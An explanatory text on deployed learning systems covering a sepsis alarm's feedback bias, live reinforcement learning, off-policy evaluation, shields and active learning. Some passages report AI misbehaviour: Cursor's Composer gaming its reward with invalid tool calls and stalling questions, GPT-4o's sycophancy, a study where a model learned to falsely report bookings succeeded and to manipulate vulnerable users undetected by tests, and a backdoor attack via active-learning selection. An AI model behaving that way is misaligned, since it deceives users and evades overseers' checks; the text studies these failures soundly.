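Dropping every flagged patient from the training set was the most effective remedy that Adam and colleagues tried on hospital data. It needs no new equipment and puts no patient at risk. For the sepsis alarm, however, it would remove the 80 most informative patients and leave the 20 cases that the alarm had missed. The new version would have to learn to recognise typical sepsis from older records, which gradually go out of date.

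Colacci and colleagues suggest removing only the flagged patients who did not have the predicted outcome. This keeps more positive cases but deletes the 120 real false alarms along with the 48 successes. A model trained only on recent data would then learn that everyone with these readings develops sepsis, and it could never learn to raise fewer false alarms.

Software is also poor at finding the false labels. Adam and colleagues tested three detection methods, and none did better than chance on credit data. In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, removing patients whose care the model had changed improved some measures but did not restore specificity.

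### Recording treatment and adjusting for it

The hospital could do better if it knew which patients doctors had treated because of the alarm. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking the patients whom predictions affect. Tracking them takes staff time, and doctors' answers may be unreliable, since a doctor who was already worried about a patient may not be able to say whether the alarm changed the treatment decision. Adam and colleagues suggest asking for the doctor's opinion just before and just after the prediction appears, but only for a random sample of patients, to limit the disruption.

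Giving the model the treatment as another input is an obvious next step, and it can backfire. Doctors treat the sickest patients, so a model may learn that treatment is a sign of high risk and raise its scores for people whose risk the treatment has lowered. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, instead estimate how many outcomes the treatment prevented and add them back:

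**true sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (recorded cases + prevented cases)**

For the sepsis alarm, this gives 1 − 20 / (52 + 48), or 80%, which is the correct answer. In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, recorded sensitivity was about 40% too low in relative terms when the model had increased treatment by 16 percentage points. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believed that treatment prevented 40% of cases instead of the actual 60%, it would calculate a sensitivity of 73% and might retrain a model that still worked well. To estimate the effect from ordinary records, researchers must account for everything that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and no test can confirm that they have. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, while many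 sepsis alarms recalculate the risk every few minutes.

### Holding some patients out

A holdout avoids most of these assumptions. The hospital switches the alarm off for a random group of patients, who still receive ordinary care, and retrains the model only on their records. These records show what happens when the alarm has no influence. Patients who had a score but no treatment can't replace this group, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) compares a random holdout to a clinical trial that continues for as long as the model is in use. It also calls the FDA's 2019 proposal for updating devices after approval potentially seriously flawed, because such updates can introduce bias.

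The holdout harms some of the patients in it. If the hospital held out 10% of patients, it would see one sepsis case a day among them and need 300 days to collect 300 cases. The alarm would have flagged 240 of those 300 patients, and treatment would have prevented sepsis in 144.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to use a holdout can be less ethical than using one, because a biased score harms everyone who relies on it. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the total harm from a well-chosen holdout grows more slowly than the population. Serving eight times as many patients would raise it only about fourfold. Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin.

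Two of the same researchers later helped to set limits on the use of holdouts. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) compare a Scottish score for the risk of emergency admission within a year with a widely used American sepsis alarm. They consider a holdout defensible for the Scottish score, because family doctors have many other sources of information and any harm from withholding the score would probably be small and slow. For the sepsis alarm, they conclude that a holdout would grossly violate research ethics, even with consent. Sepsis can kill within hours, and patients already in hospital with it are too ill to volunteer.

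Other ways of choosing the holdout also have drawbacks. Using volunteers would be easier to justify, but they tend to differ from other patients, so a model trained on their data could be less accurate for everyone else. Switching the alarm off for whole hospitals would treat all patients at each hospital alike, but care would then depend on where people live.

The cleanest remedy is therefore unavailable for the sepsis alarm once it is in general use. The hospital could get some of the benefit earlier by introducing the alarm one ward at a time, in random order, and using the wards still waiting as a temporary holdout. No ward would lose a working alarm, and the hospital would get a sound estimate of how many cases the alarm prevents. Later corrections could start from that estimate, though they would become less reliable as treatments changed.

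## Reinforcement learning in live systems

So far the sepsis alarm has produced scores, and doctors have decided what to do next. Reinforcement learning can train software to make that decision too.

### State, action, reward and update

Suppose the hospital adds software that decides where each alarm goes. The alarm flags about 20 patients a day, of whom eight would develop sepsis without early treatment. The software can page either the ward doctor or a rapid-response team, and it learns in four steps:

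1. It reads the state, which includes the patient's readings, the time and the staff on duty.
2. The policy gives each action a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities.
3. Five days later, the hospital records a reward of 1 if the patient has not developed sepsis and 0 otherwise.
4. An update makes rewarded actions more likely in similar states.

Policy-gradient methods use this formula for the update:

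**new parameters = old parameters + step size × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken**

Suppose the policy has one parameter, θ, and pages the response team with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% at θ = 0. If the software pages the team and the patient stays well, the gradient is 0.5, so with a step size of 0.1, θ rises to 0.05 and the probability to 51.2%. The update is the same if the patient would have stayed well without the page. The policy improves only because the better action earns more reward over many patients.

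Sending alarms is roughly a bandit problem, because the action affects the reward for this patient but not which patient comes next. In the full reinforcement-learning problem, an action also changes the next state. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studies sepsis treatment as a full reinforcement-learning problem. Every four hours, the policy chooses one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward arrives only at the end of the stay, so the learning method has to work out which earlier decisions helped.

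Q-learning, a common method, does this by keeping an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state:

**new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + δ × best value in the next state)**

Here α is the weight given to new information, and δ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. With δ = 0, the formula is the same as the running average used earlier to illustrate online learning, and the problem is a bandit problem.

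### Learning before release or in service

A policy can finish learning before anyone uses it. OpenAI trains new versions of ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, tests them and then releases them (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Such a policy can still act badly, and people can exploit it. But it makes its training mistakes before it has users, and testers can examine the exact version that will be released.

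When a policy learns while in use, its mistakes affect real people. Companies accept this because people are hard to simulate. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer for its Composer model much more easily than it can simulate the programmer.

Policy-gradient learning also encourages frequent releases. The update formula is reliable only when the rewarded actions came from the policy being updated, so each update makes the existing data out of date. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains that Cursor therefore deploys each new version of its autocomplete model to collect data for the next update, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A policy-gradient system learns much more slowly if each release has to wait for a thorough test. A sepsis model that learns from recorded outcomes can wait for such a test because it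 can still use last month's records.

### The cost of exploration

Exploration means trying actions that are not known to be good. Without it, software that starts by paging the ward doctor might never switch to paging the response team, even though that works better. The simplest method is to usually take the action that looks best, and otherwise take a random one.

If the software picks at random for 10% of the 20 daily alarms, half of those go to the ward doctor anyway, so one patient a day goes to the response team. Suppose the ward doctor prevents 60% of sepsis cases, as before, but the team has further to come and prevents only 40%. Then 16% of flagged patients develop sepsis with the doctor and 24% with the team, so exploration causes about 29 extra cases a year.

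Exploring at this rate also produces an answer slowly. After 90 days, the margin of error on the team's 24% is almost nine points, too wide to distinguish it from 16%. After a year, the margin is about four points, which is narrow enough. Exploring more would give the answer sooner, but it would take about the same number of patients and so do about the same harm. If the hospital stopped exploring permanently, its estimates would go out of date as staffing and treatment changed.

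Exploration does less harm in Cursor's autocomplete than in the hospital, because a bad suggestion only briefly distracts a programmer. Exploration in the hospital is an experiment on patients, and it raises the same ethical problems as withholding the alarm from a random group.

### When the reward differs from what people want

The reward is a measurable substitute for what the operator wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "reward hacking" when a system optimises the substitute instead of the intention behind it. Suppose that, to avoid the five-day wait, the hospital rewards the software whenever a doctor marks an alarm as useful, and lets it hold back alarms it predicts doctors will dismiss. The software could earn a high reward by raising alarms only for visibly ill patients, whose doctors need an alarm least.

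Cursor's autocomplete shows how closely behaviour can follow a reward. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25, so the best policy makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Those figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the gain was mostly fewer unwanted suggestions. The reward does not measure whether the accepted code is correct or secure.

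Jackson and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Cursor's model Composer had learned to exploit two loopholes in its reward. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits.

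The Composer team argues that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also more likely to be caught, since users who are trying to get work done will object. This is plausible for code that fails to run, but much less so for faults users can't see or for answers they like but that harm them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

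The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish a measurement of how much the ratings contributed.

The update generally scored well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results. The user trial was weak evidence because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had trained the model to earn better ratings, so they couldn't reveal what was wrong with using them as a reward.

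By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They changed its system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

GPT-4o changed through a released update and was not learning continuously from its users during those four days. A system that updated itself from the same ratings would probably have changed in smaller steps, but expert testers would not have had time to object before each one. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics are good.

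### Experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training on user ratings goes further in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with safety training, and had other language models play its users. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

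Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error and disliked hearing about one. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval. When only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

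Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. In the 2% case, the model's scores were no worse than before training. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model switched from lying to the subtler tactic of trying to talk users out of making the booking.

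Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and they acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Their experiments therefore can't show how often live training produces manipulation, but they show why average satisfaction is a poor check on it, because a model that harms 2% of its users can keep the other 98% satisfied.

### When others adapt

The reward for an action can also change because people respond to it. If the software sends most alarms to the response team, the team takes longer to reach each patient, so sending an alarm to the team works less well than when the software did so rarely. The problem is harder when other learning algorithms are responding to the action.

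Economists have studied this most closely in pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two competing firms that each set prices by Q-learning. In every period, each algorithm saw both firms' previous prices, chose one of 15 prices and received its firm's profit as the reward. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they could not communicate, yet their profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

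The algorithms had learned to punish price cuts. When one lowered its price, the other temporarily did the same, and both then gradually returned to high prices. When the researchers removed the algorithms' memory of past prices, which made punishment impossible, profits were only modestly above the competitive level. Testing either algorithm against a rival with fixed prices would not have revealed the problem, because the high prices depended on both algorithms learning to respond to each other.

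Researchers disagree about whether this could happen in a real market. With typical settings, the algorithms needed 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if prices change hourly. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, add that the firms must commit to the same algorithm, start it at the same moment and use the same settings, even though another pricing rule would earn more. They argue that so much coordination suggests an explicit cartel.

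Frick (2026) answers the objection about time in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*. Newer algorithms reached high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices change hourly. In 36% of the cases tested, learned punishments made a price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a firm could usually have gained only a few hundredths of a percent by cutting its price. But Frick gave two identical firms the same algorithm, so the objection about coordination remains. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler pricing systems can raise prices without learned threats or exact synchronisation between firms, so punishment may not be necessary.

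Evidence from real markets comes mainly from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise a study that identified adopters by sudden changes in how they set prices. Adoption raised profit margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted than where none had. An earlier version of the study, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), found that in two-station markets, margins rose only if both stations adopted.

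This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. It does not show that the algorithms learned to do so, because the researchers could not observe which software each station used. Two stations might have bought the same product, whose vendor could coordinate their prices directly. Most of the research concerns markets with two sellers, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out. Theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder with more sellers. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, profits fell as sellers were added but remained well above the competitive level with three or four.

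### Judging a policy before it acts

The hospital can estimate how a new policy would perform from records of the current one. The usual method, importance weighting, gives each past case more weight if the new policy would be more likely to take the recorded action:

**estimated reward = average of (reward × probability of the action under the new policy ÷ its probability under the current policy)**

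Suppose the hospital wants to evaluate a policy that always pages the response team. The current policy does so for a random 5% of flagged patients. After 30 days the hospital has these records:

| Alarm sent to | Patients | Stayed well | Weight of each patient | Total weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward doctor | 570 | 479 | 0 ÷ 0.95 = 0 | 0 |
| Response team | 30 | 26 | 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 | 520 |

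The new policy is worse than the current one, but the estimate makes it look better. The estimate is 520 ÷ 600, or 87%, while 505 of the 600 patients, or 84%, stayed well under the current policy. With the response team, only 76% of flagged patients stay well on average, but in about one in eight samples of 30, at least 26 will.

The estimate is noisy because it depends entirely on 30 patients, each counted 20 times. If chance had sent 36 patients to the team and 31 had stayed well, the estimate would have been 103%, which is impossible. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) gives a common measure of the problem, the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 30, although the hospital has 600 records.

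Two adjustments reduce the noise but add some bias. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases, which rules out impossible values in this example. Operators can also cap the weights, as *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains. However, a cap of 10 would lower the hospital's estimate from 87% to 43%, which is far too low.

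A safer rule accounts for the noise. The hospital calculates a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a multiple of its standard error, and accepts the new policy only if this bound is better than the current policy's result. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a typical approach as choosing the candidate with the highest bound and keeping the current policy if no candidate passes this test.

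For the response team, the standard error is about 17 points. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the estimate gives a lower bound of 59%, and the true value should exceed such a bound about 95% of the time. Dividing by the sum of the weights raises the bound to 76%. Both bounds are below 84%, so the hospital correctly keeps its current policy. The rule also delays good changes. If 90% of the team's patients really stayed well, the hospital would typically need about 68 of them, or more than two months of exploration, before the better of the two bounds passed 84%.

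The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The current policy must sometimes take every action that the new one would take. If the hospital never paged the response team, it would have no records to weight.
- The operator must know how likely the current policy was to take each action. The hospital knows this for its own software but would have to estimate it for doctors' decisions.
- Future patients and staff must respond as past ones did. A busier response team would break this assumption.
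- The method for calculating the bound must suit the data. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) notes that weighted rewards often include rare, very large values, and that policies accepted by a standard t-test are only "semi-safe". The calculation for the response team has the same weakness.

Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. If the hospital tested a new candidate every night and none was better than the current policy, about 18 a year would still pass a test with a 5% error rate.

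Long sequences of decisions make the noise much worse, because the weights multiply. If a new treatment policy is twice as likely as the doctors to choose each of a patient's six recorded doses, that patient's weight is 64. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated drug policies for stroke with records of 44,894 Korean patients. Even with only two decisions per patient, the effective sample was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 patients. Pei and colleagues get fewer extreme weights by choosing only among doses suggested by a model of doctors' past decisions.

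Rhee then used a different method, which fits a model of long-run value instead of weighting cases. It seemed to show that the learned policy did better than doctors, with a p-value of 0.0002. But the reward was based largely on patients' disability three months later, which mostly reflects how ill they were on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the part of the reward that a patient's initial condition predicted, the apparent gain shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. A confidence bound would not have caught this error, because it measures only the uncertainty in the reward the operator chose.

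### Shields

A policy with a good average reward can still cause a rare disaster. A shield is software that blocks particular actions, however high their expected reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that either gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

Engineers build a shield from a safety rule and a model of how the environment responds to actions. Software uses the model to work out which states are safe. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller can keep following the safety rule from there on, whatever the environment does. The shield blocks every action that could lead out of the safe states.

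Suppose a robot travels at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2 metres to stop, so the shield must force it to brake at least 2 metres from a wall. The robot will then never hit the wall, even in its first hour of learning. But if the floor is wet and the brakes work half as well, the robot needs 4 metres to stop. If the shield still makes it brake at 2 metres, it will hit the wall at about 1.4 metres per second, even though the shield worked as designed.

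When outcomes depend partly on chance, a shield can limit only the probability of harm. The shield in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) blocks an action if its risk is too high compared with that of the safest available action. If engineers set the limit too strictly, the policy can't explore enough to find good actions.

The need for an accurate model is the main obstacle outside simple settings. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software generates the model, but the settings are small simulated grids where an agent must avoid lava or a pursuer. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) notes that the original method gave strong guarantees under quite restrictive assumptions. The paper's method uses a learned model of the environment and gives a probabilistic guarantee instead.

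Nobody has an exact model of how sepsis develops, but the hospital could still use a simple shield that prevents the software from withholding an alarm for any patient whose blood pressure is below a set level. This would guarantee an alarm for every such patient, provided the reading was correct and reached the software. The software could still miss cases of sepsis, because some patients develop it before their blood pressure falls.

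### Backup controllers

A backup controller takes over from the learned policy completely. Engineers choose a controller simple enough to analyse mathematically, and calculate the range of states from which it can always bring the system to safety. A monitor checks the state continuously and switches to the backup before the system leaves that range. The system then stays safe however bad the learned policy is, so engineers don't have to verify the policy again after every update.

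This guarantee also requires an accurate model of the physical system, working sensors and a monitor that switches in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that safeguards may fail to prevent harm when sensing is degraded. It also notes that no single response is always safe. Stopping at once can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, so the backup may have to put the load down first.

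The hospital's natural backup is the original locked alarm, with every alarm going to the ward doctor. The evidence for it is a validation study, which is weaker than a proof. Deciding when to switch to it is also harder than for a robot, whose monitor can measure its distance from a wall many times a second, whereas the hospital waits five days for each outcome. The hospital could switch whenever the software raised far fewer alarms than usual in a day, but this would not detect a policy that raised the usual number for the wrong patients.

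## Active learning, and how its failures differ from those of online learning

The nightly sepsis alarm normally trains on every patient's outcome, but an active-learning model gets labels only for the cases an algorithm picks. Errors usually take longer to reach users, because people have to label the cases before anyone can retrain the model. But the model's errors on cases the algorithm never picks can last indefinitely.

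### One round of active learning

Sepsis starts with an infection, but suppose this hospital's doctors record infections only in free-text notes. The hospital builds a second model that reads a patient's notes and estimates the chance of an infection. It classifies a patient as infected if the score is at least 50%. The hospital has 10,000 unlabelled records, and its senior doctors have time to review 500. One round of active learning has four steps:

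1. The current model, trained on a few labelled records, scores all 10,000.
2. A selection rule picks 500 of them.
3. Doctors read the 500 records and decide whether each patient had an infection.
4. Engineers add the new labels to the training data and retrain the model.

The simplest selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases with scores closest to 50%:

**next case = the unlabelled case with the smallest |p − 0.5|**

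Here p is the model's estimate of the chance of infection. For questions with more than two possible answers, Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes picking the case with the highest entropy:

**entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ**

The sum runs over the possible answers. A yes-or-no score of 50% has the maximum entropy, 1 bit, and a score of 2% has 0.14 bits, so both rules pick the same cases when there are two answers. In one of Settles's examples, a model learning to tell baseball articles from hockey articles was 81% accurate after 30 labels with uncertainty sampling and 73% accurate with random selection.

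A committee method trains several models on the same labels and picks the cases on which they disagree most. Settles notes that two or three models can be enough. Diversity methods pick cases unlike those already labelled. One version in *Diversity-Based Active Learning* (2026) measures the straight-line distance between the input values of a candidate and those of a labelled case. Engineers can also multiply a case's uncertainty by its average similarity to the other cases, which makes outliers less likely to be picked.

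### Blind spots

Suppose 300 of the 10,000 patients take steroids, which can suppress a fever. The model gives each of them a score of 2%, although 20% of them (60 patients) have an infection. Uncertainty sampling selects 500 records with scores near 50%, so doctors never review these 300. Retraining gives the model no direct evidence that their scores are wrong, and the next round is likely to skip them again.

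A random audit of 500 records would include about 15 of these patients, three of them with an infection. If the 2% scores were right, a group of 15 would contain three or more infections only about 0.3% of the time. The audit would give staff the records they need to find the problem, but they would still have to notice that the three infected patients all took steroids.

A committee of models might not help, because they learn from the same labels and can all be confident in the same wrong answer. A diversity method would help only if patients on steroids stood out on the distance measure the engineers had chosen.

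In *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009) showed how a blind spot can form. They trained models to find names of people and types of cancer in text, using a dataset they had built so that words for cancers outnumbered words for people by more than nine to one. When the first labelled sentences contained neither, the model learned to find cancers but confidently missed people. It kept missing them until the system had requested labels for more than 4,000 words, or almost 30,000 words when it requested whole sentences. The model recovered only after it happened to classify a few names of people as possible cancers, with low confidence, which led the system to request labels for them.

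The researchers designed that dataset to provoke the problem. In a real biomedical dataset, where the rare and common terms often shared a sentence, labelling whole sentences largely avoided the problem. Starting well remains difficult when there are no labels, and *DEUCE* (2025) describes uneven class sizes as an open problem in that situation.

### Why chosen labels make a misleading test

Suppose the infection model misclassifies 400 of the 10,000 records, an error rate of 4%. The 500 records with scores nearest 50% are the hardest, and the model misclassifies 200 of them. An engineer who tested the model on only these 500 would report an error rate of 40%.

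That mistake makes the model look worse than it is, which is fairly harmless. The trend across rounds can mislead in the other direction. If the error rate on the next batch of chosen records fell to 20%, the model would seem to be improving quickly while still missing all 60 infected patients on steroids. Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006) concluded that the bias in actively chosen training sets makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned a class, and gave evidence that no general and efficient remedy exists. *Active Testing* (2021) calls this bias far more harmful in testing than in training.

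Engineers can correct the error rate if they leave part of the selection to chance. They weight each labelled case by the inverse of its probability of selection, as in the method for judging a new policy from old records. Suppose doctors label a random 400 of the 500 records nearest 50%, and a random 100 of the other 9,500:

| Scores | Records | Labelled | Expected errors found | Weight of each | Weighted errors |
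|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest 50% | 500 | 400 | 160 | 1.25 | 200 |
| All others | 9,500 | 100 | About 2 | 95 | About 200 |

The weighted errors add up to 400 in 10,000, or 4%, whereas the unweighted error rate would be 32%. The weighted figure has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for a plain random sample of 500, because each error in the second row counts 95 times. Levonian and Lee's *Tradeoffs in Sampling and Search for Early Stage Interactive Text Classification* reports a similar trade-off, in simulations of text labelling, between improving a classifier and estimating its performance without bias.

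Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out the weights for the usual procedure, in which a rule picks cases one after another and never picks the same one twice:

**weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)**

N is the number of records, M is the number of labels, and q is the probability of picking this record at step m. If every remaining record has the same chance of being picked, each weight is 1. When 500 records are picked from 10,000, the first one picked gets a weight of 0.14 if it had ten times the average chance, and 9.6 if it had a tenth of the average chance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the weighted error rate is correct on average for a fixed model.

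The proof requires every unlabelled record to have some chance of being selected. If the hospital always took the 500 records nearest 50%, the weighted estimate would be 2%, half the true rate, because the 200 errors elsewhere would never be counted. Engineers can meet the requirement by making a small share of the picks at random, much as a reinforcement-learning system explores. Even with the weights, training data is not a fair test, because a model tends to do better on cases it has learned from.

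The weights are less useful for training than for testing. They improved simple linear models, but neural networks trained with them did no better, and sometimes slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues explain that a neural network tends to fit its training data too closely, and active learning's emphasis on hard cases partly offsets this.

Choosing test cases deliberately can save work. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a model that needed little compute to predict where a language model would do badly, then sampled more test cases there and applied the weights to correct for the uneven sampling. For the same number of labels, the median error of their estimates was 32% lower than with random testing. One combination of models did poorly on a dataset of film reviews, which they traced to its many wrong labels.

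### Hard cases and labelling mistakes

A score near 50% can mean that the model has seen too few similar cases, in which case a label helps. It can also mean that the input doesn't contain the answer. If a patient's notes are missing a page, a doctor may be able to label the case from the laboratory results, but that label can't teach the model to find the answer in the notes.

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found in *Mind Your Outliers!* that examples a model cannot learn can cancel out the benefit of active learning. They tested eight selection methods on four datasets, with five models that answer questions about pictures, and no method reliably beat random selection. The models failed to learn between 25% and 30% of the examples, such as questions that required reading text in the picture or knowing outside facts, and the selection methods picked these first. After the researchers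 removed half of the examples, mostly the unlearnable ones, active learning was up to two or three times as efficient as random selection. However, they identified the unlearnable examples by first training a model on all the labels, which an operator with a limited budget would not have.

People also make more mistakes on hard cases. If the doctors mislabelled 3% of ordinary records and 15% of difficult ones, 500 chosen records could add 75 wrong labels to the training data, compared with about 15 in a random sample. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 144 people who work on language technology. Those who had used active learning named hard cases as its main labelling obstacle. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) lists fatigue, attention and mood among the causes of wrong labels, which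 the model then learns.

The damage may be smaller than these figures suggest. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) simulated labellers who made more mistakes on difficult cases, using three public datasets on tumours, banknotes and telescope signals. Mistakes concentrated on hard cases reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling more than random mistakes did, but only in the tumour data. Even with 30% of labels wrong, uncertainty sampling performed at least as well as random selection when averaged over a whole run. The study used small datasets and a simple statistical model.

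The obvious remedy is to have someone else relabel doubtful cases, but this uses up the labelling budget. In experiments with simulated labellers, *ActiveLab* (2023) found that relabelling appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong. At lower error rates, the hospital might do better to have the doctors label new records.

### Language models as selectors and labellers

*From Selection to Generation* (2025) surveys active learning systems in which language models choose which cases to label, write new cases or supply the labels. If a model can label cases cheaply enough, it could label all of them, which would make selection unnecessary.

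*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) compared human and machine labels for hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, while human labels for 3,800 comments cost $316. Classifiers trained on the larger machine-labelled set did better on a human-labelled test set than those trained on the human labels. This result depended on asking GPT-5.2 the same two questions as the human labellers, whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed these groups negatively.

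The choice of model mattered too. GPT-5.2 marked 21.8% of the comments as hostile, close to the 21.7% in the human-labelled test data, while the open model Qwen3.5 marked 30.6%. Some versions flagged too many comments about border control and competition for jobs. A language model may make the same mistake on every comment about a subject, and a classifier can learn that mistake as a rule, whereas a tired doctor's mistakes are partly random. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that people are still essential for evaluation.

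Other results are mixed. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) reports that labels from language models are often not good enough for real applications, and gets better results by combining several models and giving special treatment to labels the models disagree on. *From Human Annotation to Automation* (2025), a study of opinions in Arabic text, reached 82% accuracy on one dataset with either 650 machine labels or 750 human ones. For the infection model, a language model could label all 10,000 records and the doctors could check a random 500. That audit would cover both the labels and any group that uncertainty sampling would have missed.

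### Attacks on the selection rule

Attackers can also exploit a predictable selection rule. If they know that a system asks for labels on cases with uncertain scores, they can alter inputs to make their scores uncertain. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, did this with pictures that also carried a hidden trigger. They gave every altered picture its correct label, assuming that human labellers would not notice such slight changes, but the retrained model still misclassified other pictures that contained the trigger. The attack succeeded up to 94% of the time when altered pictures made up 0.5% to 1% of the unlabelled pool.

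Selection can increase the effect of a small amount of poisoned data. If an attacker altered 50 of the hospital's 10,000 records, a random sample of 500 would include two or three of them. A selection rule that picked all 50 would make them 10% of the new labels. Careful labelling would not prevent this, since the doctors' labels would be correct.

Zhi and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the model's parameters and alter new data before selection. This assumption fits an insider, or someone attacking a model whose parameters are public, better than an ordinary user. Their experiments used small image datasets, so the attack's success rate may not carry over to medical notes.

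### When random selection does as well

Active learning often saves few labels, which makes its blind spots and misleading tests harder to accept. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, found that it improved results by only 1% to 4% over random selection. Adding altered copies of labelled examples, or also learning from unlabelled ones, improved results by up to 60%. Active learning still added a little on top of those methods. In the TikTok study, none of the selection methods reliably beat random selection.

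*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one active method for choosing pairs of answers to train language models on people's preferences, with automated judges in place of people. The method brought almost no improvement over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. In a few runs, active selection did prevent a collapse. One small model trained for harmlessness lost an average of 10 to 12 points on general tests with random pairs, depending on the judge, and hardly any with active selection. The largest model tested had seven billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's leading systems.

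Small gains are also hard to measure. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that published results for random selection differ by up to 13% between studies that use the same data and settings. A gain of 1% to 4% over a single random run could therefore be luck. The paper treats repeated random runs as the minimum standard of comparison.

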